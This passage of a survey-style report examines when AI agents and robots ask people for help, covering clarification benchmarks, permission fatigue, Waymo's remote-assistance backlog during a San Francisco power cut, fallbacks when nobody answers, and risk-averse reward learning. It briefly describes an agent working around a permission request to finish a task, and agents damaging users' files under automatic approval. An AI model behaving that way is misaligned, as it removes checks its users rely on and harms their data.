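The hidden gaps can also provide a training signal. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and -0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. The per-question rewards alone make a question worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap. Training improved the model's questions and its success on new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, although each test set had only 30 tasks.

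*CLEAT* (2026) presents another recent training method. In one test, its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask on about 84% of all instructions, vague and clear.

### What newer models do

Muse Wonder 1.0 leads Scale Labs' current HiL-Bench ranking with a score of 79.67, followed by MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.32. Current models still differ widely on this test, though these scores may not be comparable with the success rates in the table above.

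*PersonaCUABench* reports how often recent models asked clarifying questions on tasks that involve finding information. GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%, although users often left requirements out. The models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% were about something the user had omitted, while 53% were about requirements the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

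Even well-chosen questions often didn't help. When agents asked about an omitted requirement on an information task, they then met it in only 10 of 33 cases. They met the same requirements 61% of the time when working from the original request. This was partly because 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that weren't in the task and 9% contradicted it. A real user might answer more accurately, so tests like this one may underestimate the value of asking.

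An agent also has to act on what it learns. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) asks agents to build whole software projects from vague requirements. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored one point lower overall. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests an agent's knowledge of a client's requirements separately from its code, which helps distinguish a failure to find out what the client wants from a failure to build it.

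### When to ask during a task

An agent may ask a question too late for the answer to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer changes as an agent works through a long task. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work. Information about inputs, such as which file to use, remained useful until about halfway through. After that, asking any kind of question led to worse results than never asking, perhaps because the agent had already built too much on a wrong assumption.

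But an agent can also ask too early to know what is missing. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of their database tasks without access to the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A sensible compromise is for the agent to read the relevant files first, ask about the goal before changing anything, and wait to ask about particular inputs until they come up.

The user also has to be there to answer. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted more than 45 minutes. A user who has left the desk won't see a question promptly, so what the agent does next depends on the developers' rules for unattended agents.

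### Interruptions and habitual approval

Every question takes some of the user's attention, and permission requests can take a lot of it. Anthropic reports that in a typical Claude Code session, the user sends about four prompts, and each leads to around ten actions. A user who had to approve every action would make about 40 decisions per session, few of which would reveal anything about what they want.

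Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening, but acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

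Other studies suggest that people who still approve actions often do so without much thought. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button simply to dismiss them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The study found no sign that the agents' submissions had become easier to review, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, which counts against the explanation that reviewers had learned to trust good code.

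Careless approval can lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the permission request didn't explain what the action would do. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any instructions.

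Habitual approval is also poor evidence about preferences. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or a need to keep working, not a wish for the agent to make the same decision in future. An assistant that learned from every click could become confident about a preference the user doesn't have.

Developers can reduce the number of requests and make each one more informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step, as Claude Code's Plan Mode does. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* limits each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, so a careless click permits less. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether the user could undo the action.

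Asking users to approve a plan suits decisions about the overall approach, which is where Anthropic says users most want a say. But a plan can't cover a gap the agent hasn't found yet. If the agent discovers halfway through a task that nobody defined "quick", it still has to interrupt someone or guess.

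## What happens when many machines ask a few people at once?

An AI assistant's question to its user competes for attention only with whatever else that user is doing. But a fleet operator has a small staff to answer many machines, so one machine's question can delay answers to the others. Driverless cars are the best-documented case because California's regulators and a US senator have pressed companies to explain in writing how their cars get help.

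### A car asks and a person advises

In *remote assistance*, a driverless car asks a person elsewhere for help. The person looks at the scene through the car's sensors and replies with information or advice, while the car's software stays in control. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how Aurora's trucks may ask about an unusual road closure and follow the advice only if they can do so safely. Six other companies sent similar letters to Senator Edward Markey. Motional's cars, for example, stop at a blocked pickup area and send a proposed plan, and the person can approve it or suggest an alternative, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. Tesla's staff can, as a last resort, drive a stuck car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour.

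Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, uses software to match each car's request with an available person trained for that kind of request, rather than assigning particular cars to each person. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and then the person can help another car. Requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

Many of these requests concern facts about the road, such as whether a school bus has its stop signs out. Others are closer to questions of preference, such as whether to wait for a jam to clear or change lanes. Both kinds take up a person's time and delay the machines behind them in the queue. But a car can often settle a question of fact by itself as its view improves. Waymo says in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a human agent answers. A question about preferences would usually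 stay in the queue until somebody replied, so a fleet that asked mainly about preferences might need more staff for the same number of questions.

### Staffing and delays

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 cars, although some of the cars will have been parked. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, says the fleet has since grown to roughly 4,000 and relays a report that Waymo wants 8,000 by the end of 2026. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* counts more than 3,800 vehicles but still cites the earlier figure of 70 agents. If 70 people had to serve the planned 20,000 cars with the same workload as in February, each car would have to ask 85% less often. Waymo says that its cars ask less per mile as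 the software improves, and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly.

Outsiders can't check that improvement. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies declined to say how often their cars get help. Waymo's other figures allow only a rough estimate of the most requests its staff could handle. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 400 miles a minute. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 140 requests a minute, or one for every 2.8 miles of driving. The usual rate is probably well below that, because staff working at full capacity would have long queues every day.

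The companies said more about signal delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its US centers and 250 milliseconds from its centers in the Philippines. Markey's office worries that a slow connection could make advice out of date, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Delay is less dangerous with remote assistance because the car still brakes and steers itself.

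Waymo and Markey's office use "latency" to mean only this network delay. A car waits longer for an answer, because it also has to wait for a free agent and for that agent to reply. Waymo says the total averages "a matter of seconds". If it were ten seconds, the network would account for 0.3 seconds with an agent in the US and 0.5 seconds with one abroad. A queue can add minutes, whereas moving every agent to the US would save a fifth of a second per request.

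### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a person to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for answers.

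The timeline below combines a filing by Waymo (2026) to California's utilities commission with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | Some signals are already dark, but Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters arrive at the failed substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
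| About 3 PM | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| 5:14 PM | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays on the way; it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 PM | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold at 5:53 |
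| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 PM | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars entered or were already in the affected area. They stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports this as more than 1,500 cars, but that is the number of stops. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars.

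These figures don't measure the effect of the backlog alone. Waymo points out that traffic jams and other drivers caused some of the stops, and the car at the substation was in the way well before requests surged. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes 42 is too low because its staff were too busy to record everything, but it says the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

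The surge also affected people trying to get the cars moved. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says Waymo attributed slow answers on its emergency services hotline to the number of requests. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, including one call that lasted 53 minutes, and spent more than two and a half hours on the line in total, mostly on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Waymo's later explanation largely fits this view. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and it hadn't adapted them to a larger fleet. It could have foreseen the need, since California "loses power all the time", as the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center says in Axios' *Power outage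 shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. It has also added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In March 2026, the company told city supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it couldn't say how many people it had added and wouldn't commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" notices to its software.

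### Why the questions arrive together

A company can plan for its usual number of requests if its machines ask independently. Suppose, with invented rates, that 3,000 cars each send a request every 30 minutes on average, or 100 a minute in total. Seventy people who take 30 seconds per request can clear 140 a minute. The number of requests per minute would rarely exceed 140, because its standard deviation is only 10.

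The assumption that requests are independent fails during a power cut. Suppose 800 cars start meeting dark traffic signals, and each sends an extra request every four minutes. The total rises to 300 requests a minute, and the backlog grows by 160 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take about eleven minutes to reach an agent.

If the extra requests then stop, the staff can clear only 40 old requests a minute while handling new ones, so the backlog lasts another 40 minutes. One unnecessary request at the start of the surge makes the queue one place longer for the full 50 minutes, which adds 50 minutes to the other cars' combined wait. A trigger based only on the asking car's own delay leaves out this added wait. During a power cut, a confirmation that is worth requesting on an ordinary day may delay the fleet far more than its benefit justifies.

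If each car sent one request and then waited, the queue would be shorter because it couldn't hold more requests than there were cars. With 800 cars waiting, the delay would be about six minutes. But stopped cars can also cause new requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, and suggests that sorting requests poorly can make delays spiral. If every 100 waiting requests in the example led to five more each minute, the backlog after ten minutes would be about 2,080 instead of 1,600.

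Thirty more agents would reduce the original backlog from 1,600 to 1,000. Halving the extra requests would reduce it to 600, and removing four-fifths of them would prevent it. This favors Waymo's approach of telling the cars about a blackout, as long as they can cross dark signals safely without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings suggest that they can, but don't prove it, because a person may have confirmed some of them. Zoox's letter to Markey describes another option, saying that the company monitors how busy its staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

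Questions about preferences may be easier to combine than requests to cross dark intersections. Each intersection has its own traffic, so permission to cross one doesn't apply to the next. But if a flood leaves red mud on every path in a district, and 50 delivery robots ask whether people mind tracks in it, one answer could work for all of them. The software would first have to recognize that the robots were asking the same question.

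### A wrong answer about a school bus

Even a prompt reply can do harm. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

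The car then asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. There was no crash, and the NTSB is still investigating.

Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driver's license or saw an outdated image. The first is less likely because the agent was in the US, and Waymo's agents without US licenses work overseas. The NTSB hasn't published a cause or indicated that the agent was overloaded.

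The companies say their cars will reject unsafe advice. Markey's office argues that this incident casts doubt on that claim. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, but it's harder for the car to check an answer about something it was unsure of.

The car can still weigh the answer against what it had already observed. Suppose agents are right 98% of the time. If the car was 70% confident that the bus was loading, a "No" should reduce its confidence to about 5%. If it was 95% confident, the probability would still be 28% after the "No", so the car should stay where it is and ask another agent. A second "No" would bring the probability below 1%, provided the two agents' errors were independent. But if every request needed two agents, the 70 agents in the queue example could clear only 70 requests a minute, fewer than the cars send on a normal day.

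### Choosing which machine to help

Answering requests in order of arrival ignores how much each delay matters. Suppose three cars are waiting and each needs a minute of one person's time. The first to arrive loses 1 unit per minute until its request is complete, the second loses 2, and the third loses 20 because it is blocking an ambulance. Helping them in order of arrival loses 1 + 4 + 60 = 65 units, while the reverse order loses 20 + 4 + 3 = 27. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that answering the most important question first is optimal if every answer takes the same time, only a person can answer, and the machines have no other work to do while they wait.

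The company also has to know which requests are important. A car may not detect an ambulance stuck behind it, and Smith points out that software treating each car independently may not identify the one that has to move first.

The problem is harder when the robots' situations change while they wait. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten of 100 robots to help, and the best choice may be different a minute later. Researchers call this a *restless bandit* problem. One solution gives each robot a score called a *Whittle index*, which is the penalty for helping at which assisting the robot now and leaving it alone are equally good. The staff then help the robots with the highest scores. This is much faster than comparing every combination, because each score depends on only one robot. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* cites work by Dahiya and colleagues (2022) that establishes conditions for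 using this method to share operators among robots.

People also differ in what they can do. A remote operator can't pick up a cable from the floor, for instance. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) proposes assigning each failure to the most competent person while balancing the workload between remote and local staff. *HELP* (2026) gives two people separate jobs so that neither has to keep switching tasks. One controls robots remotely, while the other watches them on site, resets them and decides which ones the remote operator should take over. In its usual setup, the two supervise twelve robots at once. That's far fewer machines per person than at Waymo, but these robots are still learning and need physical help.

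*Fleet-DAgger* (2022) considers how to allocate people while robots are learning. Most earlier work assumed that the robots' policies were fixed, so helping one robot didn't affect how well the others did later. If the whole fleet learns from each correction, the best robot to help may not be the one in the most trouble. Suppose help is worth 5 units to a robot with an unusual jam and 2 units to a robot with an unfamiliar package. If 50 robots will soon meet such a package and can all learn from one demonstration, helping the second robot is worth 100 units.

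*When Should AI Agents Ask?* models AI agents that search for information and may find what they need even after asking a person for it. Searching takes time away from an agent's other work, but the agent can keep working while a person prepares an answer. To decide which agents get help, the method solves the problem exactly for two tasks at a time and uses the results to assign a value to the person's attention.

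A penalty for asking that increased as the queue grew would discourage routine questions during a surge. It could also discourage important questions from machines that underestimate a danger and so undervalue the answer.

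## What should an agent do when nobody can answer?

A long queue can delay an answer until after the agent has to act. Sometimes nobody can answer at all, because the supervisor has gone home, the network is down, or the user has left an assistant running overnight. The agent then needs a fallback, which its developers have to choose in advance.

### How cautious should the agent be?

Suppose the delivery robot reaches the strip of red ground and gives the harmless, mildly bad and ruinous hypotheses probabilities of 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01. Crossing scores 4, 2 and -46 under them respectively, and the detour scores 0 under all three. The robot could choose the option with the best average score or the one with the best worst case. A rule in between averages each option's score over only the worst part of the probability, such as the worst tenth. For crossing, that tenth includes the ruinous hypothesis's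 0.01 and 0.09 from the mildly bad one, so crossing scores (0.01 × -46 + 0.09 × 2) / 0.1 = -2.8.

| How the robot scores crossing | Score | Its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everything | 2.82 | Cross |
| Average over the worst half | 1.64 | Cross |
| Average over the worst tenth | -2.8 | Detour |
| Worst case | -46 | Detour |

The robot crosses if it averages over more than the worst 24% and takes the detour if it averages over less. Developers have to choose this share by deciding how much ordinary performance they will give up to avoid a rare disaster, because they can't work it out from facts about the ground.

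Statisticians call the tail average *conditional value-at-risk*. Unlike the value-at-risk in ActiveVaR, it always includes the worst hypothesis, in proportion to its probability. Value-at-risk at the 95% level would leave out the ruinous hypothesis because its probability is only 1%.

A worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but this also makes it sensitive to far-fetched hypotheses. If the robot had a hypothesis under which driving past the houses on the detour scored -60, it would cross the red ground, however improbable that hypothesis was. Neither rule helps if the robot's set of hypotheses leaves out the ruinous one.

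### Driving around lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning on simulated robots in 2017. The designer wrote a reward function for a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robots then had to reach a target on maps where 5% of the cells were lava. One robot followed the reward function as written. The other used inverse reward design to sample reward functions that the designer might have intended, then planned the route with the highest worst-case score across them. The researchers measured how often each robot drove onto lava.

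In the simplest tests, the robot's software had a feature for lava, but the designer had never considered what weight to give it. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava. In a variation where two sensors disagreed about the lava cells, it headed for a target that both sensors recognized.

The harder tests removed the lava feature and described each cell by 50 noisy numbers. When the written reward was a weighted sum of those numbers, the results were about as good as in the simplest tests. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first labeled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target. The labels made it harder for the cautious robot to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that matched the training behavior, and it also had to work out how uncertain that sum was.

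The cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. An agent that can ask later will eventually find out about the gold. If nobody ever answers, it will keep avoiding the gold, so this kind of caution works better when people are away briefly than when they are gone for good.

### Worst case by step or by route

A robot can plan for the worst case over a whole route or at each step. Suppose a route crosses a red strip and a blue one. One hypothesis subtracts 10 points for the red strip and nothing for the blue, and another does the reverse. A longer route loses 15 points under both. If the robot scores whole routes, crossing both strips loses 10 under either hypothesis, so it crosses. If it assumes the worst at each step, it counts a loss of 10 for each strip, or 20 in total, and takes the longer route.

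The step-by-step version worked substantially better in the lava tests, even though it seems too pessimistic, since no single hypothesis penalizes both strips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because their robot had only a sample of the possible reward functions. Suppose there are three unfamiliar surfaces and each sampled function has an independent 10% chance of penalizing each surface. With 20 samples, there is a 68% chance that every surface will be penalized by at least one sample, but only a 2% chance that at least one sample will penalize all three.

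### Caution needs a reference point

Adding a constant to every option's score under one hypothesis doesn't change which option that hypothesis favors, but it can change which option has the best worst case. In the red-ground example, the detour scores 0 under every hypothesis and crossing scores 4, 2 or -46, so a worst-case rule picks the detour. If developers had instead set the score of crossing to 0 under every hypothesis, the detour would score -4, -2 or 46. Its worst case would be -4, so the same rule would send the robot across the red ground.

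Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points:

- If the starting position has the same score under every hypothesis, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- If the reference is the average behavior in training, the robot tends to imitate that behavior.
- The robot can also compare each route with the other routes available on the map.

Imitating the training behavior worked best. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and they expect the best choice to depend on the situation. Another solution is to compare regret, which is how much an option could lose compared with the best one. Regret doesn't depend on where zero is. Crossing could lose 46 units, while the detour could lose only 4.

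### Learning which action is safe

Developers could tell an agent which action is safe, but they would have to do so for every task. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an agent could work out the safe action from experience.

Their agent looks at handwritten digits and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of them label the digit, earning 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. The eleventh always earns 0.25. The researchers call it "ask for help", although the agent never sees that name and nobody replies. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent must respond to pictures of clothing and letters. A shoe has no correct digit label, so asking for help is the sensible choice.

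The training method works as follows:

1. It trains 2,000 neural networks to predict the reward for each image and action.
2. It draws N of these networks and finds the k under which the agent's current policy scores worst.
3. It adjusts the policy to score better under those k.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 100 rounds.

The policy is cautious when k is small relative to N. With k = 1 and N = 10, for example, crossing the red ground would score about -2.6 on average, close to the -2.8 for the worst tenth of the hypotheses.

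The agent can find the safe action because help earned the same reward for every digit. All the networks therefore predict a reward of about 0.25 for help, even when the image shows a shoe. Their predictions for the ten labels differ, so each label gets a low predicted reward from at least some of the networks.

The table shows how often the agent asked for help. The most cautious policy used k = 1 and N = 20, and the plain learner used a single network.

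| Images | Most cautious policy, one image at a time | Most cautious policy, all images together | Plain learner, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 89% | 29% | Under 2% |
| Letters | 68% | 6% | About 1% |
| Familiar digits | 2% | Almost never | Almost never |

The agent was much more cautious when it planned for one image at a time, for much the same reason as when it planned step by step around lava. The method could pick the networks that were worst for that image, rather than those that were worst on average over thousands of images. Even then, the agent labeled many letters that resemble digits, such as *o*, *s* and *z*, instead of asking for help.

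A second task had no help action, and its labels differed only in how much was at stake. Labeling an image as 9 earned 10 if correct and lost 1.22 if wrong, while labeling it as 0 earned 1 or lost 0.22, so a blind guess had the same average score whatever the label. On images of clothing, the two most cautious policies systematically chose lower labels than the plain learner did.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues then combined the two tasks and marked each image with a signal for whether help was available. Asking earned 0.05 when help was available and lost 1.22 when it wasn't. The cautious policies asked much more often than the others when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose lower-stakes labels instead. However, the agent had learned in training what the signal meant and how much it would lose by asking when no help was available. A robot whose network connection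 fails may not get such a clear signal.

Caution also depended on having enough training data. In another version of the help task, the researchers added noise to the rewards and varied how many digits the agent trained on. With 1% of the digits, making the method more risk-averse no longer made the agent more likely to ask, because the networks hadn't learned that help earned a small but dependable reward. With 10%, the effect returned and was stronger than with the full set.

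The final test used a simulated car on a two-lane road. The car earned 1 point for each space it moved forward. It lost 2 points for each ditch space it drove over, and twice its current speed for hitting an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When they later appeared on the road, the plain learner almost always drove at full speed, while the more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some networks had generalized from crashes in the ditch to crashes on the road, and planning for the worst cases gave those networks more influence.

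Mohammedalamen and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do, so their method handles uncertainty only about rewards. It also has to calculate a policy's exact value in every round, which is practical only in small environments. They present the method as an addition to human judgment and safety planning, not a replacement.

### Avoiding unfamiliar mud

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar idea to a wheeled robot in a realistic 3D simulation of a village. A person drove the robot along asphalt roads in an area with some grass and no mud. The robot then had to reach targets in places that also had mud.

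A standard method of learning from demonstrations left the weight on mud at its initial value of 0 and gave grass a negative weight because the driver had avoided it. As a result, the robot preferred mud to grass. Ellis and colleagues instead considered 64 possible reward functions, in which each of the three surfaces had a weight of -2, -1, 0 or 1. They computed the probability of each function given the demonstrations, then used those probabilities to choose one weight for each surface before deployment.

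The table compares the standard method with a version of the new one that started with no preference between surfaces. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Scenario | Share of time in mud, standard method | Share of time in mud, new method | Path length, standard method | Path length, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 21% | 327 | 336 |
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 267 | 436 |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 465 | 455 |

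In the second scenario, the robot avoided the mud by taking a path 63% longer. Another version, which started with some information about which surfaces to prefer, reduced the time in mud to 6% in the first scenario.

To make the robot cautious, Ellis and colleagues had it use the lowest possible weight, -2, whenever its uncertainty about a weight reached 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, it used the average. But the highest uncertainty in their results was 0.981, for mud, so this rule never took effect and the averages produced all the improvement. The possible weights they chose were -2, -1, 0 and 1, which average -0.5, so any surface the robot knew nothing about would start with a negative weight. This choice may be part of the reason the robot avoided the mud.

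With a stricter threshold of 0.95, that version would have given both grass and mud a weight of -2, so a robot that had to leave the road would have had no reason to prefer the grass.

### Waiting, undoing and doing part of the work

These methods all choose among the actions that complete a task. An agent may also be able to stop, do only part of the task, or choose an action that someone can undo later.

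| Fallback | Where it works well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | A robot can park out of the way | The delay causes harm, or the stopped machine blocks others |
| Choose a reversible action | An assistant can archive old files instead of deleting them | Nobody checks before the archive expires |
| Do the undisputed part | The crust is the same for every pie | Early work rules out some of the later options |
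| Save the question and do something else | The agent has other tasks and no deadline | Repeated postponement amounts to a decision |
| Imitate a trusted default | The new situation resembles the old ones | The default is unsafe in the new situation |

The longer an agent waits, the more it loses. If the delivery robot loses 0.01 units for each second it waits, it has lost 4 units after 400 seconds. That is the most it could lose by taking the detour, so a long wait makes sense only if the detour has other drawbacks.

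Reversible actions can be worthwhile even when the agent is nearly certain what the user wants. Suppose archiving some old files wastes 1 unit of the user's time, because the user will have to delete them later, and deleting files the user wanted wastes 100. The agent should archive the files unless the chance that the user wants them is below 1%. This reasoning doesn't apply to sending an email, because the recipient will remember the original even after a correction.

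To do only the undisputed part of a task, an agent has to know which parts are in dispute. In Gulati and colleagues' tests, answers about a task's goal lost their value very early, which suggests that much of the work that seems neutral depends on what the user wants. An assistant that doesn't know whether a report is for experts can safely collect the data, but it shouldn't write the introduction.

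An agent can combine several of these fallbacks. For example, it could archive the files, finish the work that doesn't depend on them, and save a question for the morning. It also needs a limit on postponement. In Electric Elves, an agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times.

### When a driverless car should stop

Driverless cars have a formal version of the stopping fallback, called the *minimal risk condition*. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip can't continue. The trip might have to end because the car breaks down, the driving software fails, or the car meets conditions the software wasn't built for.

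Where the car stops matters a lot. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes ranking stopping places, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* also argues for a hierarchy, because a car's systems can degrade in many ways. The terminology is still developing, and SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) classifies the ways such vehicles stop.

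The Stanford post also distinguishes the best stop a car can make from the best stop people should expect of it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be unable to reach the shoulder, so stopping in its lane is the best any driving software could do. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may also have to stop in its lane because it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. But the wheels and the road are fine, so the Stanford Center for Internet and Society counts this as a failure of the software, even if stopping was the right response.

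This distinction affects which level of automation developers can claim for their cars. On SAE's scale, a level 3 car needs a person to take over when the software can't continue, while a level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If any stop counted as a minimal risk condition, a car that simply braked in its lane whenever nobody took over would qualify as level 4.

Stopping in traffic can be more dangerous than moving. Suppose a car stopped in a lane has a 0.1% chance each minute of being hit by another vehicle, and creeping to the shoulder with damaged sensors has a 1% chance of causing a crash. If help will take more than about ten minutes, the car should move. Stopping can also harm people far from the car, as when a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut. The Stanford post's definition mentions only the risk of a crash. BSI's phrase "or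 other loss" is broad enough to cover the ambulance's delay, but a car can't account for that delay unless it detects the ambulance or someone tells it.

The companies' letters to Senator Markey describe what their vehicles do when remote help fails. In Aurora's letter, Interiano writes that a truck would make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if a specialist didn't respond for any reason. Motional's letter says a car that loses its connection will move to a safe position or stay in one, and the company may send staff if it can't solve the problem remotely. Waymo's letter says its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move out of the lane at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

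These descriptions come from the companies themselves and cover vehicles that have detected a loss of contact. In the power cut, the cars could still reach Waymo, but the answers were slow. A car waiting for a slow answer needs a time limit after which it treats a late answer as no answer. It also needs to start looking for a place to park before the limit, while it can still choose where to stop.

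### Rules for unattended AI assistants

An AI assistant has no equivalent of a road shoulder, so its developers rely more on written guidance. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, ask clarifying questions as appropriate, and limit side effects. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI's explanation of the document, says that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

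Together, these instructions suggest that an assistant left to sort a user's photo collection overnight can choose folder names the user didn't specify, because the user can easily change them. If it finds near-duplicates, it shouldn't delete the blurrier copies on the assumption that the user wouldn't want them, but it can put them in a separate folder and leave a note.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. But it says clear rules make the most sense when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. For an unattended agent, that reasoning would favor firm limits on destructive actions and more freedom over details such as folder names.

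Under the constitution, Claude should give the highest priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, ahead of being helpful. This matters when a user is away, because an agent that works around a permission request to finish on time removes a check the user may have been relying on. The agent can't tell from silence whether the user approves, since the user may be asleep.

Written guidance doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always act as the constitution describes. Compliance can also be hard to judge, because people reading the same rules may disagree about whether a reply follows them.

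In HiL-Bench and the tests by Pu and colleagues, simulated users were there to answer clarifying questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about cases where nobody can answer. Researchers could test those cases by keeping the simulated user silent and checking which assumptions the agent made, whether it reported them, and whether the user could still undo the results.

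## Why can a neural network be confident about inputs unlike its training data?

A question or a fallback helps only if something triggers it. Most triggers depend on numbers that a neural network computes, such as a confidence level, a predicted reward or a distance from the training data. These numbers can look normal even when the situation is unfamiliar.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. These units divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the network's output is a linear function of its input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that such a classifier becomes overconfident far from its data:

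1. Take almost any input and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor. This traces a straight line away from the origin.
2. The line can't leave a region and come back, because every region contains the straight line between any two of its points.
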